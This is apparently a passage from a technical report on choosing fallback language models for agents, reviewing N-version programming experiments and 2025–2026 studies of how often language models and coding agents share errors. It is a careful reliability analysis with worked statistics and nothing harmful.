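Their argument needs a change before it applies to failover. At Sizewell B, both systems monitor the reactor continuously, so one can make up for the other's failure. After a cut-off, only the backup is left, so the primary's reliability no longer helps. Leaving aside *C*, the bound during the cut-off is qB, or 1 in 100 with the same values, instead of 1 in 100,000.

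A harness therefore gets the full benefit only if the simple system runs alongside the primary from the start. In the power-line job, the harness could block any command to close a switch while a crew holds a clearance. This rule can't finish the isolation, but it can stop either model from re-energising the line by remote command. It would fail if the company's records wrongly showed that the crew had handed back its clearance, which is the kind of shared problem that *C* represents.

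### Whether a language model could qualify

A language model is a poor candidate for the "possibly perfect" backup. Littlewood and Rushby expect strong evidence for the claim that a backup is possibly perfect, including a precise statement of the safety requirements, a formal proof that the software meets them, and final tests without a single failure. If the backup fails even one of those tests, the developer can no longer make the claim and has to replace the backup.

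Even a very capable model can fail on a tiny problem. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested models on every problem up to a given size to find where the first error appears. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, multiplied correctly for all numbers up to 126 but got 127 × 82 wrong. It could tell whether a string of up to four binary digits contained an even number of ones, but made a mistake on 11000.

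Sato mainly tested models without tools, and newer models may get much further. Even so, the results of exhaustive testing apply only to the exact prompt tested. When Sato worded a multiplication prompt in five different ways, Qwen2.5-14B's error-free range ended at values from 26 to 43. A fallback model receives a different record each time it takes over a job, so no team could test every possible input.

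In principle, a team could check every answer in one narrow case, where each input is one of 64 fixed status codes, the prompt never changes, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. But the team could then store the 64 answers in a table and stop using the model, so a later change to the model or its settings could not alter them.

A language model can more easily fill the role of the complex system, for which a team only has to show that failures are rare. According to Littlewood and colleagues, about 4,600 tests without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 task in 1,000, and about 46,000 are enough for 1 in 10,000. The tests have to resemble the tasks the system will handle in use, so tests of a fallback should include half-finished jobs and reflect the causes of switches to it. A language model could also write the simple backup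 program, along with a proof that software can check. The claim of possible perfection would then apply to the program, and the model would not need to run during the job.

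## Experiments with independently written programs

N-version programming means running several programs written independently to the same specification and taking a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

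The task was to write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an object on radar. The program receives up to 100 two-dimensional points and settings such as lengths and radii. It tests 15 conditions, such as whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius. It then uses rules supplied with the input to combine the results into a decision to launch or not. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, including the intermediate results.

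Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project, answered their questions by email, and sent any general corrections to everyone. They had already rewritten the specification because an earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it.

Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The sets differed because a common set could have removed the same faults from every program and made the programs look more independent than they were.

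Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed a case if it crashed or got any of the 241 values wrong. The million cases represent about twenty years of operation if an unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes.

The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. The worst failed in 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But the programs often failed on the same cases:

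| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

To find out how many coincidences chance would produce, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If the programs fail independently at rates p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that none fails on a given case is:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − p₂₇)

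A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of coincidences at 127 in a million cases, about a tenth of the number observed.

The test statistic measures the gap in standard deviations, where *K* is the observed number of coincidences and *n* is the number of cases:

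z = (*K* − *n*P) / √(*n*P(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The result was 100.51.

Voting still reduced failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated from the same data that a single program failed on average on about 698 cases in a million, and a majority vote of three programs on about 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a vote of three would have failed on about one case in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

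### The faults behind the shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half appeared in two or more programs. In one shared fault, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons to six significant digits. Angles of 0.0002 and 0.0004 radians differ by a factor of two, but both have a cosine of 1 to six digits.

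This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. Another shared fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and all 37 of those cases were among the 231.

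Different mistakes can also make programs fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced some shared failures to apparently unrelated errors. They concluded that certain inputs cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once, so two programmers can make different mistakes that show up on the same input.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes another way this can happen, called error masking. Suppose two programs each decide whether any of several sources is feeding a power line. Each wrongly reports a dead source as live in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. If another source is live, the program is still correct to answer "live", so the mistakes affect the answer only when every source is dead.

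If the line is dead in 10% of cases, and each program gives a wrong answer in 5% of those cases and no others, each is wrong in 0.5% of all cases. Multiplying the two programs' overall error rates predicts that both are wrong in 0.0025% of cases. The true figure is 0.025% (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.05), ten times as high, even though neither program's mistakes affect the other's.

Most conditions in the launch program have this form, since they test whether at least one set of points has some property. Bishop therefore suggests that the program may be close to a worst case for error masking. The tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's results shouldn't be taken as typical of other software.

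### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped to propose N-version programming, and from three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have given different results. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered them point by point:

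- Programmers. Avizienis and Lyu objected that the programs were coursework by individual students, whereas UCLA had paid teams of two to work full-time over a summer. Knight and Leveson replied that all these experiments used students, and that they saw no reason why pay would prevent similar mistakes. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that program's failures were correlated with those of a student who had none.
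- Process. Joseph said that without required development standards the programs' quality was doubtful. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method of earlier UCLA experiments, and that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average. The programs in one of those UCLA experiments had failed on 27%, though its test cases may have been unusually hard.
- Testing. The critics considered 200 test cases far too few. According to Knight and Leveson, the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only screened them for the experiment. In a separate study, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.
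- Voting. Joseph argued that if most programs fail in different ways, the vote produces no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. A recount that voted on each output value separately gave identical results.
- Scale. The launch specification was six pages long, and the shortest program had about 300 lines. UCLA's flight-control specification had 64 pages, and its programs had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson pointed out that both are tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines.
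- Specification. Avizienis said that the launch specification lacked the essential features of N-version programming, but didn't name them. Knight and Leveson had kept it short on purpose, to tell programmers what to compute and not how. UCLA's longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.
- Isolation. Avizienis found no documented rules to keep the programmers apart. Knight and Leveson pointed to the page of their paper that set them out, and noted that the two universities were 3,000 miles apart. All the correlated failures involved programs from both.

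The critics also cited UCLA's own results, in which the 82 faults that teams removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote compares outputs, so what matters is how often programs fail together. The published UCLA papers had not tested that.

Knight and Leveson had a stronger argument than their critics about independence, which their experiment was designed to test. The critics' broader point about the development process has some support from a later flight-control experiment by Lyu and He, which used a stricter process and more testing. Bishop reports that three programs voting together failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single program in that experiment. After a second round of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Better development leaves fewer faults for programs to share, but these results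 don't show that the remaining failures are independent.

### A larger experiment for NASA

NASA sponsored a bigger experiment in 1985, with a more closely controlled process. Sixty programmers at four universities developed and certified 20 programs, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) analysed in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The programs estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on four faces of an instrument, and must identify which sensors are faulty.

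The testing was much heavier than in the launch experiment. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), each program went through 75 acceptance tests, 1,196 certification tests, and then more than 900,000 cases that simulated operation.

The programs still didn't fail independently. Bishop reports that a vote of three failed, on average, only a quarter as often as a single program. Between 60% and 80% of the possible groups of three masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, but about a tenth of the groups reduced failures by 20% or less.

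Some shared faults came from the specification. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 61 distinct faults that system testing found in the 20 programs. Seven were common to several programs, and most of those were trivial. Only two were difficult, and ambiguities in the specification caused both.

Other shared faults came from a situation the programmers hadn't expected. A program could locate a faulty sensor by making six comparisons between readings from neighbouring faces. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, found that five programs with different code, written at three universities, mishandled cases in which four of the six comparisons failed. Most of the teams seem to have assumed that this wouldn't happen.

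Walker and Caglayan attributed correlated failures in 14 pairs of programs to related mistakes, and listed 17 other pairs whose mistakes were unrelated. Developing the programs at different universities did not significantly reduce the number of related mistakes. An organisation that chooses a fallback model from another supplier in the hope of avoiding shared errors is relying on a similar separation.

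Cai and colleagues repeated the task in Hong Kong in 2002, with 34 student teams and a corrected specification. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 operational tests. Only two pairs of programs failed together, and both pairs included the same badly written program. One pair failed together in 25 cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance from their failure rates, and the other in 32 cases, compared with about 37 expected.

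The cleaner specification probably contributed to this better result, but the experiment can't isolate its effect. The teams were also larger and used a different programming language, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests before being accepted.

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

In *N-version design versus one good version* (1997), the software engineer Les Hatton accepted that independently written programs do not fail independently, and asked whether a budget is better spent on several ordinary programs or one very good one. He concluded that diverse programs running in parallel are significantly better than even a state-of-the-art single program, especially where failures are expensive.

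In Knight and Leveson's data, a vote of three programs was 19 times more reliable than an average single program. A team that put all its effort into one program would have to make it 19 times more reliable than average to do equally well. By Bishop's figure for the NASA programs, a fourfold improvement would be enough.

Littlewood and colleagues objected that the benefit of voting can shrink as programs improve. The NASA data cover six operating states of the sensor system, some much harder than others:

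| Single program's failures per million cases | Improvement from a vote of three |
|---|---|
| 38 | 2.1 times |
| 73 | 4.3 times |
| 83 | 4.9 times |
| 472 | 3.4 times |
| 6,387 | 64 times |
| 28,928 | 12 times |

Voting generally helped least where single programs were already reliable, but the launch data show a different pattern. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs one at a time to imitate a better development process, the improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose as high as 92-fold. They acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. Still, Hatton's conclusion clearly doesn't hold for every kind of program, and a team can't tell in advance whether it holds for its own.

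### The 2026 replication with coding agents

Independent programs used to be expensive because each one needed its own programmers, but coding agents have made them cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the launch experiment with 23 language models in place of the students. The models ran in five coding harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification.

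Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case admission test. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 admitted programs on a million random cases, and 27 never failed.

The other 21 programs did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance, a difference of 29 standard deviations. One very bad program inflates the number expected by chance, which makes this ratio of about 4 to 1 look milder than the students' 10 to 1. The Pascal programs alone had 419 such cases, compared with fewer than 3 expected. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 each.

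The number repeats because many of the programs failed on the same inputs. The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of these 121 pairs, 81 combined programs in different languages and 87 combined programs from different harnesses. The published counts imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs, including the worst one, failed on the same 419 inputs.

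Suppose the primary is one of these 18 programs and has just failed on one of the 419 inputs. A backup chosen at random from the other 47 programs has a 36% chance of failing on that input too (17 ÷ 47), compared with less than 0.04% for an average program on a random input.

#### The circle mistake

Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger.

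For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains them all, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

The mistake affected programs in all three languages and from several harnesses, and these programs still passed the admission test. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so a team relying on a test of that size would usually accept both a primary and a backup with this mistake.

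#### The ambiguous angle

Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification. Two conditions test whether three points form an angle that differs from a straight line (π radians) by more than a given amount, ε. A program can measure the angle on either side of the middle point, checking whether it is less than π − ε on one side or more than π + ε on the other.

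The original specification allows programmers to use either angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the required comparison uses only six significant digits. Suppose the smaller angle is 0.500001 and its limit is 0.500003. The two numbers differ in the sixth digit, so the condition is met. The larger angle is then 5.783184 and its limit is 5.783182. Both are 5.78318 to six digits, so a program that uses the larger angle treats them as equal and reports that the condition is not met.

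Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that none of their shared faults involved an ambiguity in the specification. That may be true of the faults they found, but the specification did contain an ambiguity, which a different set of programmers exposed. Ron and colleagues say that most errors can be traced to weaknesses in the specification. The circle mistake seems to be an exception, because the circle condition seems clear and the programs used the wrong geometry.

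#### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

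The averages overstate the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times and caused 56% of all single-program failures. A vote easily removes a fault that only one program has. Without that program, the published counts imply an average of about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group of three, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

Voting barely reduced failures from the shared fault. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three. In about 31% of the groups, two members shared the circle mistake and outvoted the third.

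Choosing a good program would have helped more than voting, since all 11 admitted programs from Codex passed every test. But a team couldn't have known this from the 200-case test. The result also may not apply to other tasks, because the experiment used only one specification and one attempt for each combination of model and language. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the best ones now available, and newer models may have learned the right geometry.

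The experiment is indirect evidence about an agent that changes models partway through a job. It measures mistakes that models made when writing a program, which repeat every time the program runs, whereas a model that does the job itself may not repeat its mistake. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a fallback from a different vendor will have different blind spots.

### Correct programs that disagree near a threshold

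The two ways of measuring an angle illustrate a wider difficulty called the consistent comparison problem. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that programs that make decisions by comparing numbers they have calculated with limited precision cannot be guaranteed to reach the same decision. Each result can be correct within the permitted error, yet one may fall just below a threshold and another just above it.

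Rounding doesn't solve the problem, because it removes some disagreements but creates others. For example, if one program calculates 399.49 and another 399.51, rounding to whole numbers turns them into 399 and 400.

Bishop explains that these disagreements matter in some systems but not in others. When conditions in a nuclear reactor are right at the limit, its protection system can safely either shut the reactor down or leave it running, and new readings soon resolve the disagreement. A railway control system, however, may have to stop one of two approaching trains. It can stop either, but all the programs have to choose the same one. Designers can make the programs vote at each important decision, but this forces them to follow the same steps and may make them less diverse.

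When one model takes over from another, the same problem could cause the fallback to reverse a decision the primary had already acted on. Suppose the electricity company in the power-line example allows an isolation only if a neighbouring line will carry no more than 400 amps afterwards. The primary forecasts 399.8 amps and opens the switches. After the cut-off, the fallback forecasts 400.3 amps from the same readings, concludes that the isolation was not allowed, and tries to close a switch while the crew is at work.

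Neither forecast is unreasonable, and either decision would have been acceptable at the start. The danger comes from changing the decision halfway through. In this job, the crew's locks would keep the switches open, but an agent that moves money or reconfigures a network may have no equivalent protection.

The handover record should therefore include the decision, the figure it was based on and the actions already taken. The fallback could then keep the decision unless the situation has changed by more than the forecast's normal error. This rule should apply only to choices between acceptable options. The fallback should still check facts such as the list of power sources.

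The handover experiments did not count how often language models reverse decisions in this way, so the rate is unknown. Reversals could be more common than with ordinary programs, because models often decide by judgement instead of a calculated number, for example when deciding whether a customer's complaint is urgent.

### Voting in parallel and working alone

The programs in these experiments run in parallel, like the two protection systems at Sizewell B, whereas a fallback runs alone after a cut-off. The relevant failure rate in Knight and Leveson's data is therefore that of a single program, about 700 in a million, rather than the 37 in a million for a group of three. Keeping more models in reserve doesn't lower that rate unless the harness also runs them.

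The launch program also has no half-finished jobs. Under its specification, one run has no effect on the next, so no program ever has to continue from another's mistake. The experiments can show how likely two programs are to make the same mistake on the same input, but not whether the second would detect the first one's mistake if it took over the work.

While both models are still available, a harness could get some of the benefit of parallel programs by comparing the models' answers at important steps and stopping if they disagree. Bishop compares a pair of programs that stops on disagreement with a vote of three, pessimistically assuming that all faulty programs share the same fault. If each program is fault-free with probability *p*, the vote is safe with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*) and the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, the vote is safe 50% of the time, no better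 than a single program, and the pair 75% of the time. At *p* = 0.9, the figures are 97% and 99%.

The pair needs a safe state to stop in, and the power-line job has one. Before the agent opens the first switch, the harness could ask the primary and the fallback to list the sources of power separately, and call a person if the lists differ. At that point the fallback has not yet seen the primary's list, and nobody is working on the line. The check would catch a source that only the primary missed, but not one that both models missed.

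## Measurements of errors that language models share

Since 2025, several teams have measured how often language models make the same mistake. Most used exam questions, because a program can mark thousands of answers against a key.

### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Suppose a primary model gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong and its fallback gets 300 wrong. Both are wrong on 80 questions, and on 50 of those they give the same wrong answer. This produces two rates that are easy to confuse:

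- Joint failure: the fallback fails on 80% of the questions that the primary failed (80 ÷ 100).
- Shared wrong answers: when both models are wrong, they agree 63% of the time (50 ÷ 80).

Joint failure, where both models get the same task wrong, matters for a fallback that restarts a task, because any wrong answer it gives is a failure, whether or not the primary gave the same one. Shared wrong answers matter for a voter or a checker, because two models that give the same wrong answer appear to confirm each other, while different wrong answers would at least show a disagreement that warns of an error.

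Both rates matter when a fallback takes over a half-finished job, because it also inherits the primary's mistakes. In this example, the fallback would have made 50 of the primary's 100 mistakes itself.

### How often wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answers, using two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. The average there was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

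These baselines are low because they treat all wrong options as equally likely to be picked. Exam writers choose wrong options that look right, so even models developed separately would probably share wrong answers more often than the baselines. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, since two models that both give the right answer then count as sharing an error.

Models with common features agreed more on wrong answers. With other features held constant, sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

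More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. In the Helm regression, two models that are each one standard deviation above average accuracy agree about 16 points more often than a pair with one model a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below. On Hugging Face the difference is about 7 points. A weaker fallback is therefore less likely than a strong one to repeat the primary's exact mistake when both are wrong. Part of this effect could come from faulty answer keys, which account for a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

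Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with an existing measure that corrects for this, called error consistency:

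*k* = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, *k* is 0.5. A *k* of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and a *k* of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

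The difference c_obs − c_exp is twice the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula, because joint successes and joint failures each exceed chance by that amount. A team can therefore turn a published *k* into a joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + *k*(1 − c_exp) / 2

In the example, this gives 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, so each model fails on 55% of the questions the other failed.

Goel and colleagues then modified error consistency to create CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. CAPA is therefore more useful for choosing a voter or checker, while error consistency is more useful for choosing a fallback.

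"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA, a measure of similarity based on overlapping mistakes, to 130 models. It grouped the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both multiple-choice tests. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

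One study found that language models are lenient judges of similar models. Grading without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). A primary model that returns after an outage and reviews the work of a fallback from its own family may therefore be too generous.

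### Law, forecasts and science questions in 2026

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If this figure is the share of the models that got a question wrong that chose its most common wrong option, it may overstate agreement, because a question that only one model got wrong counts as 100%.

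A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% that the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got right. If the models had failed independently with the same accuracies, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't show that another model can nearly always answer correctly when the primary fails, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer about 99% of the time. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document the models didn't have, or to a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Changing models would not fix these failures, but supplying the missing document might.

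In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

However, the way Spiro calculates errors produces a high correlation even between unrelated forecasts. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so both models' errors include the same outcome. If two forecasters guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though neither knew anything about the events and they shared no misconceptions. All three models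 also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between models' errors on numerical estimates. Extreme quantities inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

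A small audit by Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives counts for both kinds of shared error. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
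| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus, the most advanced of the three (p = 0.07). Twelve questions are too few to determine whether the excess for Opus is real.

The Opus comparison still shows why the two rates need separate treatment. Opus got about 20 questions wrong. GPT-4.1 also got 12 of those wrong, or 60%, slightly above its failure rate of about half on all the questions. Passing Opus's 20 failures to GPT-4.1 would therefore have fixed about eight. Comparing the two models' answers would have flagged about 14, which includes those eight and six more that GPT-4.1 got wrong in a different way. In this small sample, GPT-4.1 would have been more useful to Opus as a checker than as a fallback.

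### Joint failures on coding tasks

Models also share errors on coding tasks, which, unlike exam questions, don't offer every model the same tempting wrong options. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They discarded programs that couldn't pass three basic tests, then compared which tests the others failed. On average, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, the figure was 72%.

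Stronger models' failures were more distinct in this study. This does not necessarily contradict Kim and Goel, because the studies measured different things. Strong models could fail the same tests less often and still favour the same wrong option when both get an exam question wrong. In Ron and colleagues' repeat of the launch experiment, many strong coding agents made the same mistake with the circle, which shows that they can also share a mistake without any list of options.

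Whole agent tasks are closer to the work a fallback would do. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. All 19 failed on the same 55 problems, which make up 11% of the benchmark but about half of the failures of an agent that ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands harness.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also published how often pairs of agents had the same outcome, whether success or failure. Combined with each agent's failure rate, this gives the share of tasks that both failed:

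P(both fail) = (agreement − 1 + pA + pB) / 2

In the OpenHands harness, Opus 4.5 failed 21.7% of tasks and Devstral Small failed 53.2%. Every pair of models in that harness had the same result, pass or fail, on at least 66% of tasks. Given their failure rates, Opus and Devstral must have both failed at least 20.5% of tasks, so Devstral failed at least 94% of the tasks that Opus failed (20.5 ÷ 21.7).

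The same calculation gives the ranges below. They are wide because the study gives only the lowest and highest agreement for models in OpenHands, and approximate because the published figures are rounded and a few runs are missing.

| Second agent | Failure rate on all tasks | Failure rate on tasks Opus 4.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a different harness | 21% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 51–87% |
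| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 51–91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 80–100% |
| Devstral Small | 53% | 94–100% |

GPT-5's 28% failure rate is a poor guide to its value as a backup, because it would have failed far more often on the tasks Opus had failed. GPT-5 could have solved between 13% and 49% of those tasks, and Devstral at most 6%. Opus itself solved 18% of them in another harness, through luck or because of the different harness, so switching to GPT-5 might not have been much better than trying Opus again.

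Twelve of the 55 unsolved tasks needed only small changes to one file, so the joint failures weren't all due to large or complex repairs. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they misjudged where or how broadly to make the repair, often treating the symptom instead of the cause. An agent that takes over such a repair could easily accept the previous agent's approach, because it would probably have chosen something similar.

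These figures come from one run per task, and every agent started from scratch. The models are at least about a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. If a task's tests reject valid repairs, every agent fails the task, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

### Same family or another developer

A fallback model from the same family as the primary might continue the work more smoothly than one from another developer, but it might also share more of the primary's errors. There isn't strong evidence for either claim.

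The main evidence that a fallback from the same developer makes the handover smoother is Khraishi and colleagues' finding that switches within the GPT-5 family had small effects on one of their two tests. The effects on the other test were large. A fallback from the same developer also may not receive the primary's reasoning, since Anthropic's weaker models often can't read the reasoning of its stronger ones.

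There is better evidence that models from the same family share more errors, but the effect looks modest. Kim and colleagues found a developer effect of 2 to 7 points, which is small compared with the 42% and 60% agreement between models in general. The effect also concerns shared wrong answers, so it is weak evidence of whether a fallback would fail a task it restarted. The study of numerical estimates found no clear family effect. In the coding results, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 have similar overall failure rates and almost identical ranges on the tasks Opus failed, so those data can't show which would be the better backup for Opus.

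In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This seems to be weak evidence that similarity comes from capability rather than family, because Manrique and colleagues also counted agreement on right answers, and two very accurate models often agree simply because both are right.

A team could instead choose a fallback by comparing the models' behaviour. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this with 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair, they measured how well a file-compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' answers to open-ended prompts, after correcting for the mix of characters in the text. They then measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests.

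Pairs of models whose writing was less similar in structure shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average score for agreement on errors fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. This score combines how often both models fail with how often they give the same wrong answer. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2 after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. Structural similarity might help a team shortlist fallback models, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

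The best reason to choose a fallback model from another developer is therefore probably that an incident at one company can stop several of its models at once, as the outage records show. Any reduction in shared errors would be a smaller benefit.

### Whether lower correlation makes up for more errors

In the coding data, a weaker model's failures were less correlated with those of Opus 4.5 than a second Opus agent's were, but the weaker model was still a worse fallback. Error consistency was 0.79 between the two Opus agents and 0.34 to 0.39 between Opus and the weaker model, Devstral Small. Yet Devstral failed at least 94% of the tasks that Opus failed in OpenHands, while the second Opus agent failed 82% of them.

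Devstral's errors have a low correlation with Opus's mainly because Devstral also failed on many tasks that Opus solved. Those extra failures lower the correlation but don't make Devstral a better backup. A team that picked the fallback with the lowest correlation could end up with the model that makes the most mistakes.

Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in voting. Groups of three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. But the single-model groups were still correct slightly more often, at 92% against 90%, probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests, so the single-model groups contained more good programs.

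A weaker model from another developer can still be a better choice than a stronger one from the primary's family if it completes more of the tasks that the primary fails, though none of these studies shows this happening. This advantage would also matter only when the switch follows a failed task. When the switch follows a legal order or most outages, the fallback's overall failure rate matters more for new jobs.

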